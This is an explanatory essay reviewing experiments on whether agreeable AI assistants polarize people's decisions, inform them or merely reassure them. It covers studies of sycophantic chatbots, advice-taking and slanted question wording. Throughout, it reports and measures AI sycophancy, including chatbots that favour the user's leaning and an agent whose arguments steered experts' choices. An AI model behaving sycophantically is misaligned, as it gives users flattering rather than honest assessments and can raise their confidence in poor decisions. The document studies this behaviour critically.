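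The measure cannot detect an assistant that pushes everyone the same way. If chatting makes both groups send 50 cents more, β₁ and β₂ are equal and polarization doesn't change. This kind of influence can be large. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. At several points, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would argue for. The specialists chose the option it argued for in 86% of these decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

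Conlon and Schwardmann's own data contain a milder example. On the five financial tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot lowered decisions by 0.19 standard deviations among people who leaned up and by 0.07 among people who leaned down. The change in the gap between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, although one group clearly moved.

### The gap narrowed

Without a chat, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the leanings predicted what people would choose. The baseline chat reduced that gap by about a fifth. The table gives each chatbot's effect compared with no chat, in standard deviations.

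| Effect of chatting on | Baseline chat | More sycophantic chat |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions of people who leaned up | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Decisions of people who leaned down | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Gap between their decisions | −0.216 | −0.033 |
| Gap between their confidence in each direction | −0.072 | +0.120 |

The baseline chat narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only the coffee task showed signs of polarization, and that result was borderline (p = 0.054).

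The size of the main effect depends partly on three tasks with only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. Someone who already leans towards cooperating can't move any further in that direction, so any change in their decision after a chat narrows the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replace the decisions on these tasks with participants' ratings of how certain they were, the overall reduction falls from 0.22 to 0.14 but remains statistically significant.

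With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations favoured the leaning, and the gap did not differ detectably from the control group's. The margin of error runs from a narrowing of 0.10 to a widening of 0.04, so if the chatbot polarized decisions at all, it probably did so only slightly.

People are still susceptible to sycophancy. The gap was 0.18 wider after the more sycophantic chat than after the baseline chat. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only the two chatbots, they would have correctly concluded that sycophancy pushes people apart, but they would not have learned that people were no further apart after the more sycophantic chat than after no chat at all.

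The bottom row of the table fits the first view better. Participants also rated how sure they were that the right decision lay on one side of a threshold, for example that they should send more than $1.50. The more sycophantic chatbot made the two groups' ratings diverge, but not their decisions. Someone could therefore send the same amount as they would have without the chat, yet feel surer about which side of the threshold was right.

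### Accuracy, certainty and the experts' forecasts

People's choices don't necessarily improve when they move closer together, since someone who dislikes risk should invest differently from someone who enjoys it. The seven tasks with correct answers are better evidence of whether the chats helped. On these, participants' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the baseline chat than without a chat. After the more sycophantic chat, they were between 0.04 and 0.10 smaller, depending on whether the analysis adjusts for differences between tasks and participants.

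The baseline chat also made people more certain that they had made the right decision, by 0.14 standard deviations on objective tasks and 0.12 on subjective ones. Conlon and Schwardmann treat this as a sign that participants found the advice informative, and even as an improvement in subjective decisions. The accuracy result is better evidence, because flattery can also raise certainty. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty on subjective tasks by more, 0.19 standard deviations, while giving people a more one-sided set of arguments. Cheng and colleagues or Batista and Griffiths would also expect flattery to make people more certain.

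Most researchers surveyed about the experiment did not expect the gap to narrow. Conlon and Schwardmann described it to 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict how a chatbot like the baseline one would behave. Of these, 85% correctly predicted that it would be sycophantic, and 82% predicted that, if it was, it would polarize decisions.

About three quarters of the experts who predicted a narrowing thought that sycophancy would backfire, so that a more flattering chatbot would bring people closer together. Only six of the 249 experts predicted the pattern Conlon and Schwardmann found, in which the chat narrows the gap but sycophancy reduces the narrowing.

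### Why an agreeable assistant might bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation depends on which arguments people have already thought of. Someone who leans towards the stock fund probably knows that stocks tend to earn more, and is more likely to have overlooked a reason for caution. Suppose the chatbot gives her three arguments for the fund and two against. If she had already thought of two of the supporting arguments and neither of the objections, she has learned one new reason to go ahead and two to hold back. She may become more cautious even though most of the chatbot's arguments favoured the fund.

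With the baseline chatbot, 62 of every 100 considerations favoured the participant's leaning and 38 opposed it. If their effects simply add up, the average objection must move people more than 62/38, or about 1.6, times as far as the average supporting point for the gap to narrow. The more sycophantic chatbot's considerations split 77 to 23 and the gap barely changed, so by this rough calculation the actual ratio would be a little over 3. That ratio seems plausible if most supporting points are familiar and most objections are new, but Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask participants which considerations they had already thought of.

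They suggest two other reasons why useful information might outweigh sycophancy. A little flattery may make people more willing to listen to an objection. People may also discount an assistant's praise, as an employer discounts an A from a university that gives everyone an A.

The evidence that people discount AI praise is mixed. The baseline chat narrowed the gap by 0.26 among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among those who used it less often, which could mean that regular users have learned to discount its praise. But the chat affected people who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI about as much as those who did not. If discounting were the main explanation, one would expect people who named that drawback to discount more.

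Experiments with chatbots that openly disagree with people also suggest that objections can change minds. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to change their position in a discussion with other people if they had first talked to a chatbot that opposed their views. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), political polarization declined when a chatbot from the participants' own side unexpectedly disagreed with them. However, neither result shows that the objections were new to people. Someone who disagrees with a chatbot also has more room to move towards its position than someone who already shares it.

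In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, people who used the standard chatbot did far worse than those who saw random examples. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that assistants inform people, because the puzzle gave people no evidence beyond the examples they were shown. The standard chatbot mostly supplied examples that fitted the user's guess, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot regularly raised objections. Batista and Griffiths also had no group that worked without a chatbot, so their result doesn't show that the standard one made people do worse than they would have alone.

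### Other explanations for the narrowing

Conlon and Schwardmann consider three rival explanations. If transparent flattery put people off, the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed the gap further, but it did the opposite. This is good evidence against a general backfire effect.

A second possibility is that the chat gave people more time to think. Conlon and Schwardmann reply that what the chatbot said made a difference, and that the gap did not narrow more on tasks where people deliberated for longer. Both kinds of chat lasted about three minutes on average, so time alone can't explain why only one of them narrowed the gap. But time could still be part of the explanation if three minutes of reflection brings people closer together whatever they read, and the more sycophantic chatbot's one-sided arguments cancel this out. Ruling that out would require a group that spent three minutes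 thinking about the decision without a chatbot.

The remaining explanation is noise. If a chat makes people's decisions more erratic, decisions near one end of the scale can only move towards the middle. Conlon and Schwardmann find some evidence of this in the three tasks with two options. In most of the other tasks, decisions were far from the ends of the scale, and noise would not have made people's answers more accurate.

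Another possibility is that chatbots tend to suggest compromises. In one task, three strangers could each put up to $3 into a fund that grew by 20% and was then split equally among them. One participant leaned towards contributing little, but also told the baseline chatbot that they would normally give at least half. The chatbot suggested "a moderate amount (like 40-50%)" as a middle ground. It then correctly explained that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to them, which is a reason to contribute less. The participant eventually contributed $1.61. Another participant who leaned towards contributing little talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, which told them to trust their instincts, and they contributed nothing.

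Conlon and Schwardmann chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they can't show how common such suggestions were. But if compromises were common, the gap could narrow without anyone learning of an objection they had missed. The gains in accuracy would not entirely rule this out, because when people err in opposite directions, moving them towards the middle can reduce their errors.

### Whether users or companies will push for more flattery

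A finding about two chatbots would be less reassuring if other assistants were more sycophantic, so Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about 65% were less sycophantic than the study's baseline chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the study's more sycophantic one. Sycophancy has risen only slightly among models released since 2024, and the rise may be due to chance. If it continued, the average model would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the study's more sycophantic chatbot.

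The comparison uses each model's first reply to a prewritten message, with instructions to keep replies to around two sentences. This is a fair way to compare models, but it does not show how they behave after an hour with a user who keeps pressing for approval.

Participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic chatbot either. They rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline chatbot, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference was only marginally significant. They preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by a larger margin, 5.6 points.

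*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that people consistently chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants instead chose between a chatbot that mostly agreed and one that agreed even more, which may explain the different results. People may like some agreement but tire of too much. According to *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, the disagreement that reduced polarization may also conflict with what users prefer in a conversation.

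Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether people consult AI mainly about the decisions on which it polarizes them, which could make things worse. They asked participants whether they would rather use a chat on the current task or save it for a later one, and honoured some of these choices. The baseline chat narrowed the gap by 0.20 both on the tasks people wanted to discuss and on those they did not. People asked for chats more often on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones, so they seemed to want help most where they expected it to be useful.

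### How far the result reaches

The leanings in this experiment were much weaker than the woman's wish to leave her job. Most participants had probably never thought about the task before, and they chose a leaning by clicking one of two buttons about a minute after reading about it. Few had any reason to hope that a particular forecast or tax estimate was right. It is not surprising that people partly gave up views they had only just formed. Some may also not have fully understood the task. The baseline chat narrowed the gap by 0.36 among those who made a mistake on a comprehension question and by 0.19 among everyone else, although this difference could be due to chance.

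The eight moral tasks come closest to testing how people respond when they want a particular answer, because someone who wants to keep the $3 may also want to hear that keeping it is fine. On these tasks, the baseline chat narrowed the gap by only 0.07. This change was not significantly different from zero or from the effect on the other tasks, and its margin of error includes a widening of the same size. People did not seem to take the chats as permission to be selfish. In most of the moral tasks, "down" was the less generous or less cooperative option, and people who leaned that way moved slightly in the other direction after either chat, if they moved at all. But with only a few dollars at stake, they may not have felt much need for permission.

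The tasks also have little bearing on people's self-image. Someone who invests too much in a stock fund has made a mistake, but the man who spent two years pretending to his girlfriend that he was unemployed has to consider whether he treated her badly. He has more reason to welcome an assistant's approval and resist its objections.

The conversations were shorter and more orderly than many real ones. Most participants didn't seem to feel rushed, since they stopped before the four-minute limit, but each conversation covered a new topic. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user becomes convinced of something false only after many rounds on the same question. Participants could also earn a bonus for staying engaged and on topic, which may have made them pay more attention to the chatbot's arguments than they normally would.

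The opening message always included which way the participant leaned, but only 14% of participants edited it, so the chatbot usually received a short, neutral summary that the researchers had written. The woman with the letter would choose her own words, and might describe her manager's behaviour at length without mentioning that she has no savings. An assistant can't easily raise an objection that depends on something she hasn't told it.

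Conlon and Schwardmann warn against concluding that sycophancy is harmless everywhere. They expect it could have stronger effects in "identity-laden or ego-relevant domains", and cite the experiments on politics and personal conflicts as evidence. They leave the boundary between these cases and the ones they studied for future research. One way to look for it would be to repeat the three conditions with decisions participants already face, such as whether to resign.

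## The view that people have mostly decided before they ask

The woman with the resignation letter had drafted it before she consulted the assistant. She may have wanted to find out whether leaving was sensible, or she may have already decided to leave and wanted someone to tell her it was fine. In the second case, she could have found the reply helpful, recommended the assistant to her friends, and still done what she would have done without it.

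On the third view of AI advice, it is common for people to have mostly decided before they ask. They often seek advice for reassurance, to share responsibility or to have a justification ready, so they can welcome it, and even follow it, without changing their decision. If this view is right, people's decisions should be much the same with the assistant as without it, however much they like and trust it. If the assistant's agreement instead strengthens their leanings, it should move them further in the direction they already favored, and if the assistant mostly informs them, it should lead some of them to reconsider.

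### Reasons for seeking advice

In *Trust is a two-way street*, Haran and Weisel (2025) note that researchers often assume people seek advice to make more accurate decisions, and they list several other motives. People may want to share responsibility for a decision or get a new perspective on it, which Haran and Weisel take from Bonaccio and Dalal's review of the early research, *Advice taking and decision-making* (2006). People may also want validation of their views or emotional support.

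People with some of these motives are more open to changing their minds than others. A new perspective could well stop the woman from resigning. But if she mainly wants to be able to tell her family that she talked it over first, almost any reply will serve that purpose.

People take advice for reasons other than accuracy, even in laboratory experiments. In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer gave people different amounts of training on a task and then offered them advice. Experienced participants took some advice even from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to reject help completely. People may therefore give advice some weight out of politeness.

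People also tend to ask for advice late in their search. Schrah, Dalal and Sniezek (2006), in *No decision-maker is an Island*, let people search for information and consult an expert whenever they liked. Everyone chose to get the advice, but typically only after completing more than 75% of their own search. They seemed to form a hypothesis before the advice and test it afterwards, which fits the idea that people come to an advisor with an answer in mind. They still used the advice, though, to become more accurate rather than to save effort, and they agreed with the expert more on complex tasks.

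People who seek advice usually aren't certain. According to Kämmer and colleagues, uncertainty and anxiety make people more likely to ask for advice, and overconfidence makes them less likely to. So the woman had "mostly decided" in the sense that she had a leaning but also some doubts about it. Kämmer and colleagues also report that people ask less often when advice costs money or when they fear that asking will make them look incompetent. An AI assistant lowers both barriers, so people may ask it about questions they would otherwise have settled alone.

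### Executives who asked their friends

The best-known evidence that people seek advice for validation comes from a survey of chief executives. In *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends*, McDonald and Westphal (2003) surveyed the heads of large companies in January 1999 and got usable data on 241 of them. The executives named the senior managers at other firms whom they had asked for advice on strategy in the past year, and said whether each was a friend or an acquaintance. On average, they had sought this advice about nine times, and 74% of these contacts were with friends.

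When a company was doing badly for its industry, its chief executive asked friends for advice more often and acquaintances less often. Total advice-seeking generally didn't change. Executives who relied more on friends then made fewer changes to their company's mix of products and countries over the next two years. If the company had already been struggling, more advice from friends was also associated with worse performance three or four years later. The lack of changes in strategy statistically accounted for most of these links.

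McDonald and Westphal conclude that executives under pressure seek affirmation more than objective advice. Friends tend to share an executive's beliefs, know what those beliefs are, and feel obliged to offer support in hard times. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020) describes a later study with a similar result, in which chief executives of poorly performing firms consulted internal advisers who were less likely to offer fresh insight.

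But McDonald and Westphal didn't record what the friends said. Some friends may have given an honest opinion that happened to match the executive's, since people with similar careers often think alike. The advice also may not have changed anything. McDonald and Westphal took account of whom each executive had consulted two years earlier, so the results don't just reflect a lasting preference for friends. But they didn't measure how determined each executive already was to keep the strategy. An executive who had already decided to keep it might have found friends more pleasant to talk to, and would have kept it whatever they said.

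### A donation decision with and without advice

Maier and colleagues tested whether advice makes a difference by assigning it at random in their donation experiment. They entered 423 people in a lottery for a real £97 prize, and each person decided in advance how much of it to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. One group first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a control group decided without advice.

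| Condition | Average donation | 95% interval | Confidence in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with an AI | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 | 82.7 |
| Chat with a person | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 | 83.4 |
| No advice | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 | 78.7 |

Neither the donations nor the confidence ratings differed significantly between the groups. Yet on scales from 1 to 7, people rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.64, compared with 4.35 for the human advisors, and its rationality at 5.82, compared with 4.45. The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisors, and it more often shared facts about the charity and gave reasons for its recommendations.

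The AI also affirmed the person's plan more often, in 87% of conversations compared with 47% for human advisors. These figures include implicit affirmation, such as building further advice on the plan. Both rarely challenged the plan openly (0% for the AI and 3% for humans).

People in the two advice groups had stated a provisional amount before the chat. This amount accounts for about 69% of the variation in their final donations, calculated from the statistics that Maier and colleagues report. Most people ended up fairly close to their provisional amount, but a few changed it a lot. One person cut their donation by £96 after talking to the AI, and another raised theirs by £72 after talking to a human.

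Some features of the experiment make it hard to say how much the advice mattered. The control group never stated a provisional amount, so the chat was not the only difference between the groups. Kämmer and colleagues report that people who have already made an estimate tend to end up further from the advice, so asking for an amount first may have made people harder to persuade. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they were talking to one, although donations still did not differ when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who believed it.

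Similar averages could also hide the kind of narrowing that Conlon and Schwardmann found, if generous people gave less after a chat and stingy people gave more. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't detect narrowing on their moral tasks, which are the closest to this decision, but the donation averages fit both their view and the third one.

### What the Bayes factors show

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there is no effect, because the sample may have been too small to detect one. Maier and colleagues therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here,

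Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no difference / probability of the data if there is a difference

A Bayes factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis, and larger values favour no difference. The factor was 2.37 for the AI advisor compared with no advice. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability of no difference is now 2.37/3.37, or 70%. The factor was 5.21 for the AI compared with a human advisor and 5.92 for a human advisor compared with no advice, which give probabilities of about 84% and 86%. Maier and colleagues call this weak to moderate evidence. The evidence is weakest for the comparison that matters most here, between an AI advisor and no advisor.

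The answer also depends on how large a difference is being tested for. Maier and colleagues used a standard assumption that any real difference has a 50% chance of being larger than 0.71 standard deviations, in either direction. Donations had a standard deviation of roughly £24, so this is a difference of about £17. Few people would expect a four-minute chat to have such a large effect. The Bayes factors are evidence against large effects, but they are much less useful for distinguishing no difference from a difference of a few pounds.

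People who talked to the AI donated £4.6 less than people who got no advice, a drop of 15%, but the reported figures imply a margin of error from about £10 less to £1 more. It is therefore unclear from the donations whether the AI made people less generous. A real 15% drop would matter a great deal across millions of users, and this experiment would probably not have detected it.

### An AI that came round to the user

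When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly about the donation decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 queries, whether they asked it to decide as a participant or to advise one. In the live chats, however, the AI named an amount 64% of the time, and its average suggestion was £36.7. Human advisors named an amount in only 33% of chats, but their average suggestion was similar, at £35.9.

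Maier and colleagues give two reasons for the similarity. The human advisors came from the same pool as the participants they were advising, so they had similar ideas about how much to give. The AI made similar suggestions because it accommodated the user's perspective. Researchers who ask a model for its opinion in isolation may therefore learn little about the advice it will give users.

Another explanation is that the AI becomes more moderate in any conversation, whatever the user says. It would help to compare the amounts the AI suggests when users first mention £10, first mention £80, or don't mention an amount. If its suggestions rose with the user's figure, that would be much better evidence of accommodation.

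One reason the AI had no more effect on donations than a human advisor could be that both recommended about the same thing. People might have reacted quite differently to an AI that insisted they give everything away. So the experiment doesn't show that participants had decided so firmly that no advisor could have moved them.

Still, people don't seem to have simply adopted the AI's suggestions. On average, they gave £11 less than it typically suggested. If everyone who got a figure had followed it, the third or so who didn't get one would have had to give only about £6 or £7 each to produce the observed average.

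Trust was also a poor guide to influence when people trusted the AI less. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett report that people rated human advisors as more trustworthy, yet AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas persuaded them just as much. The advice did shift people's judgements, which is a reason not to extend the third view to every moral question. People are less likely to have settled on an answer to a dilemma a researcher has just given them than to one they have lived with for months.

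### Advice that people say they followed

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) appear at first to have found something quite different in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. They recruited 2,302 people in the UK and had most of them talk to GPT-4o for twenty minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who did said they had followed its advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that such systems substantially influence behaviour.

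The study's control group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies, and 59.5% of them also said they had followed its advice. The 16-point difference suggests that people took advice about personal problems more seriously, or perhaps that the AI gave them more of it to follow. But it doesn't show how many people with the same problems would have done the same things without advice. Someone who was already planning to update her CV can truthfully say she followed advice to update it. The reports may also be inaccurate, since people had to remember what they did and may have wanted to please the researchers.

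Whether people followed the advice didn't detectably depend on the stakes. Even among people with very severe problems, 62% said they had done what the AI suggested. People were slightly more likely to follow the advice when the AI had personal information about them (77.7% compared with 73.6%). Luettgau and colleagues assigned this information at random, so this difference is better evidence that something about the AI affected what people did, or at least what they said they did.

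Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. This was equally true in the hobby group, so the improvement may have more to do with the kind of people who follow advice than with the advice. Around 6 to 8% of people in each condition got noticeably worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety.

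This is roughly what we would expect if people mostly did what they were already going to do, or if the AI changed their behaviour in ways that did little for their well-being within three weeks. For example, a person might take the AI's advice to have a difficult conversation with her manager and feel no happier afterwards.

People were more likely to say they had followed advice that surprised them, which is some evidence against the third view. If they were mostly reporting things they had already planned to do, one would expect the opposite. Luettgau and colleagues didn't control how surprising the advice was, so they can't conclude that surprise made people follow it, and surprising advice may be easier to remember weeks later. Even so, the finding suggests that some people got more from the AI than approval for an existing plan.

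### How reassurance can matter anyway

The best objection to the third view is that although people often want reassurance, it isn't harmless. Someone who has mostly decided can still have second thoughts. If the assistant's approval stops the woman from having them, it has affected what happens, even though she does what she was already leaning towards.

McDonald and Westphal found that executives who asked their friends for advice were less likely to change strategy. They argue that reassurance restored the executives' confidence in plans that weren't working. If they are right, the advice did harm by helping to keep a failing strategy in place. Their results therefore support the idea that people seek advice for validation, but also suggest that such advice can affect what people do.

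Reassurance may also make people more committed to a choice. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot barely affected the gap between people's decisions, but it made them surer of the direction they were leaning in. That added confidence hardly matters to someone dividing a few dollars once, but it could affect whether the woman turns down a counter-offer from her employer or keeps looking for work after several rejections. Sharing responsibility can also have consequences, as when people treat advice as permission to be dishonest.

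Maier and colleagues' experiment can't settle this. Confidence was four or five points higher after a chat than without one, but the Bayes factors, 2.63 for the AI and 1.52 for human advisors, were too small to rule out a real increase. People also made their final decision straight after the chat, so they had little time to develop doubts that reassurance might have prevented. Giving people a week to revise their donation would be a better test.

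The objection still depends on an assumption about what people would have done without the assistant. The executives got their reassurance from friends, and the woman might have done the same. The assistant's approval may have made little difference if she would otherwise have called a friend who always takes her side, but it could have made much more if she would have called her father.

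## Do people word their questions so that the assistant agrees?

The three views have different implications for how the woman with the resignation letter words her message. If agreeable AI strengthens what users already want, her wording reveals her preference and the assistant builds its reply on it. If AI mostly informs people, her wording shouldn't matter much, because the reply will still contain things she hadn't thought of. If she has mostly decided, she may be seeking approval, and a slanted question would be a sign of her decision rather than a cause of it.

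Suppose she has a manager who belittles her in meetings, headaches that began when he arrived, no savings and no other job offer. An even-handed message would mention all four facts and ask whether to resign now or look for another job first. She could slant it toward resigning in three ways. She could state her leaning by adding "I think I should just go". She could ask a one-sided question, such as "What would I gain by leaving now?" Or she could describe the manager and the headaches but leave out that she has no savings and no other offer.

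How much the assistant is to blame for a slanted reply depends on how the user words her question. If she says which answer she is leaning towards, the assistant could ignore that when it estimates her chances of finding work, since her leaning has no bearing on them. If she asks what she would gain, it has to list some gains to answer her, though it could add the drawbacks. If she doesn't mention that she has no savings, it can't take that into account unless it asks about her finances.

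### Stating a leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot raised different considerations depending on which way the opening message leaned, even though the messages were otherwise nearly identical. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) varied the phrasing more systematically in controlled experiments at the UK AI Security Institute. Models were substantially more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions. Sycophancy also rose steadily with the certainty the user expressed, and rose further when the user phrased the opinion in the first person.

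The user adds only an opinion here, so most of the change in the reply comes from the model. This change also seems fairly easy to reduce. Rewording the user's statement as a question before the model answered worked more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

When people state a belief and then ask a question, both usually favor the same answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model is responding to the belief or to the question's wording. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Some of its prompts state a belief that abortion is totally justified, then ask either whether it is totally justified or whether it is totally unjustified. A model that always says yes would agree with the user on the first question and disagree on the second.

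Adas and colleagues ran 160 prompts ten times each on six models and report that the models adapted their answers to the framing even on factual topics. However, half of the prompts told the model to support or challenge the user's belief, and following that instruction isn't sycophancy. These experiments also show only what happens when users state a leaning, not how often they do.

### One-sided questions

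The best evidence on how people word their questions comes mainly from search engines. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. In the first, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote a search term they would use to learn more about each. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. People with a better opinion of caffeine, for example, were more likely to search for its benefits. In a second study, 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation between their beliefs and their search terms was 0.34.

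To test the effect of such wording, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned another 1,658 people to run one of two opposite Google searches, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", then asked their opinions. A further 774 people read ChatGPT 3.5's reply to one of these searches. The last two columns of the table show the difference in belief between people given opposite searches, in standard deviations.

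| Topic | Slanted search terms | Correlation of term with prior belief | Opposite Google searches | Opposite ChatGPT replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 (see below) |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

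The 0.1 for caffeine is probably a misprint, because the paper also gives a p-value below 0.001, and a difference that small could not produce that p-value with about 190 people. Another study has a similar problem. It showed 674 people search results about either the benefits or the risks of a food they had chosen. The paper reports an effect of 1.97, but its other statistics imply about 0.35.

Searches slanted in opposite directions lead people to different beliefs, but people seldom slant their searches. On average, only 19% of search terms leaned in either direction, and prior beliefs explained 2% to 6% of the variation in wording.

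In one study, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine before and after a Google search. Some chose their own search terms and others had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Prior beliefs predicted later ones in both groups, but less strongly among people who used the broad term. Among those who chose their own terms, the wording accounted for only about 7% of the link between earlier and later beliefs (an indirect effect of 0.045, compared with a coefficient of 0.64). Ordinary wording does slant what people learn, but it seems to explain only a small part of why their beliefs stay roughly the same.

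A slanted search can also affect what people do. In an experiment with 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those assigned to search for its risks.

### Caveats and broader replies

ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the other side. The one about caffeine's benefits, for example, also mentioned insomnia and stomach upsets. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky concludes that a little caveat at the end is not enough. The caveat didn't cancel out the rest of the reply, but it may have had some effect, which the study couldn't test because it had no version without the caveat. Conlon and Schwardmann may have got a different result because their baseline chatbot raised far more objections, nearly four for every six supporting points.

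Leung and Urminsky also tested broader replies by having 793 people write their own question about how age affects mental abilities. A chatbot gave either the most relevant answer or a balanced one with several perspectives. People who got the balanced answer ended up with a view of ageing about 0.39 standard deviations more positive than the others, and found the reply just as useful and relevant. Because this result is a difference between two averages, it shows that a broader reply can change minds, but not that people with opposite views moved closer together or that their beliefs became more accurate.

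It was harder to get people to correct for their own wording. A second search did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs. In another study, Leung and Urminsky asked some of the 431 participants, before an assigned search, to consider how the opposite search might have affected their beliefs. This roughly halved the gap between people who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

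Changing the system may be more effective than warning the user. Microsoft's early AI version of Bing sometimes rewrote slanted queries, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that the effect of wording disappeared on the topics where Bing did this. The effect remained for caffeine queries, which Bing did not rewrite consistently.

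### A habit of looking for positive cases

People may ask one-sided questions without wanting agreement. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is a "positive test strategy", a habit of testing a hypothesis on cases where one expects it to hold. For example, someone who suspects that a colleague is shy will ask "Are you shy?" rather than "Are you outgoing?"

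That is often a sensible question, because the colleague can say no. The strategy fails in Wason's original number puzzle, where the rule is any increasing sequence. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" and tries only sequences that increase by 2 will never find one that breaks the rule. Batista and Griffiths used a version of this puzzle.

The strategy also fails when the answer would be much the same whatever the truth is. Klayman and Ha discuss experiments in which people had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert. They often chose to ask what the stranger would do to liven up a party, but introverts and extroverts answer that question similarly. "What would I gain by leaving now?" has the same problem, since an assistant can list the gains of leaving almost any job. "Would I be better off leaving?" is also worded in favor of leaving, but the assistant can answer no.

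The woman's question is a useful test only if the assistant sometimes answers no. Suppose an adviser says yes 90% of the time when leaving is wise and 20% of the time when it isn't. If she starts at 50%, a yes should make her 82% confident that leaving is wise (0.9/1.1). If an agreeable assistant also says yes 90% of the time when leaving is wise, but 80% of the time when it isn't, a yes should make her only 53% confident (0.9/1.7). Her question is equally reasonable in both cases, but the agreeable assistant says yes so readily that its answer is almost no evidence.

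### Chatbots and search engines

People may word their questions more one-sidedly to a chatbot than to a search engine. In Sharma, Liao and Xiao's *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), 115 Americans researched a political question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and wrote a short essay. Some used a web search system, and others used a GPT-4 chatbot with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced set of documents. On average, the percentage of a person's queries that supported their existing view exceeded the percentage that went against it by 1.5 points with web search, and by 15 and 16 points with the two chatbots.

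People made only three or four queries each, so this difference amounts to about half a query per person. The web searchers weren't necessarily more open-minded, since they opened an average of 4.5 links that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it. The neutral chatbots didn't detectably change people's attitudes or slant their essays. But when people later read one article on each side, chatbot users showed a stronger preference than web searchers for the article they already agreed with.

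In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues assigned 148 new participants to a chatbot biased either towards or against their view. The query score was 43 points with the agreeing chatbot and 12 with the opposing one, compared with an average of 16 for the neutral chatbots in the first experiment. Agreement seems to have made people's questions more one-sided, while disagreement seems to have made little difference.

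The model therefore also partly shapes how people word their questions. One participant wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and then asked for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, which reads like someone accepting an offer. Participants who used the agreeing chatbot did not rate it as detectably more biased than other participants rated the neutral ones.

### Leading questions and missing facts in real conversations

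In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) studied what people ask outside experiments, using a language model to label the messages in 11,000 health conversations from two public sets of chat logs. About 23% of the messages asking about treatment contained a leading question, such as whether a particular drug would work rather than which drug would be best. This is close to the 19% of slanted search terms in Leung and Urminsky's first study, although the definitions differ. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of the leading questions. Each judged that about a third asked about an inappropriate treatment, and they agreed on 18 of those.

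Users in the logs also leave out relevant details. One person asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic. Paruchuri and colleagues point out that patients don't always know which details matter, so an omission isn't necessarily a tactic. Omissions are hard to count because researchers can see only what users wrote.

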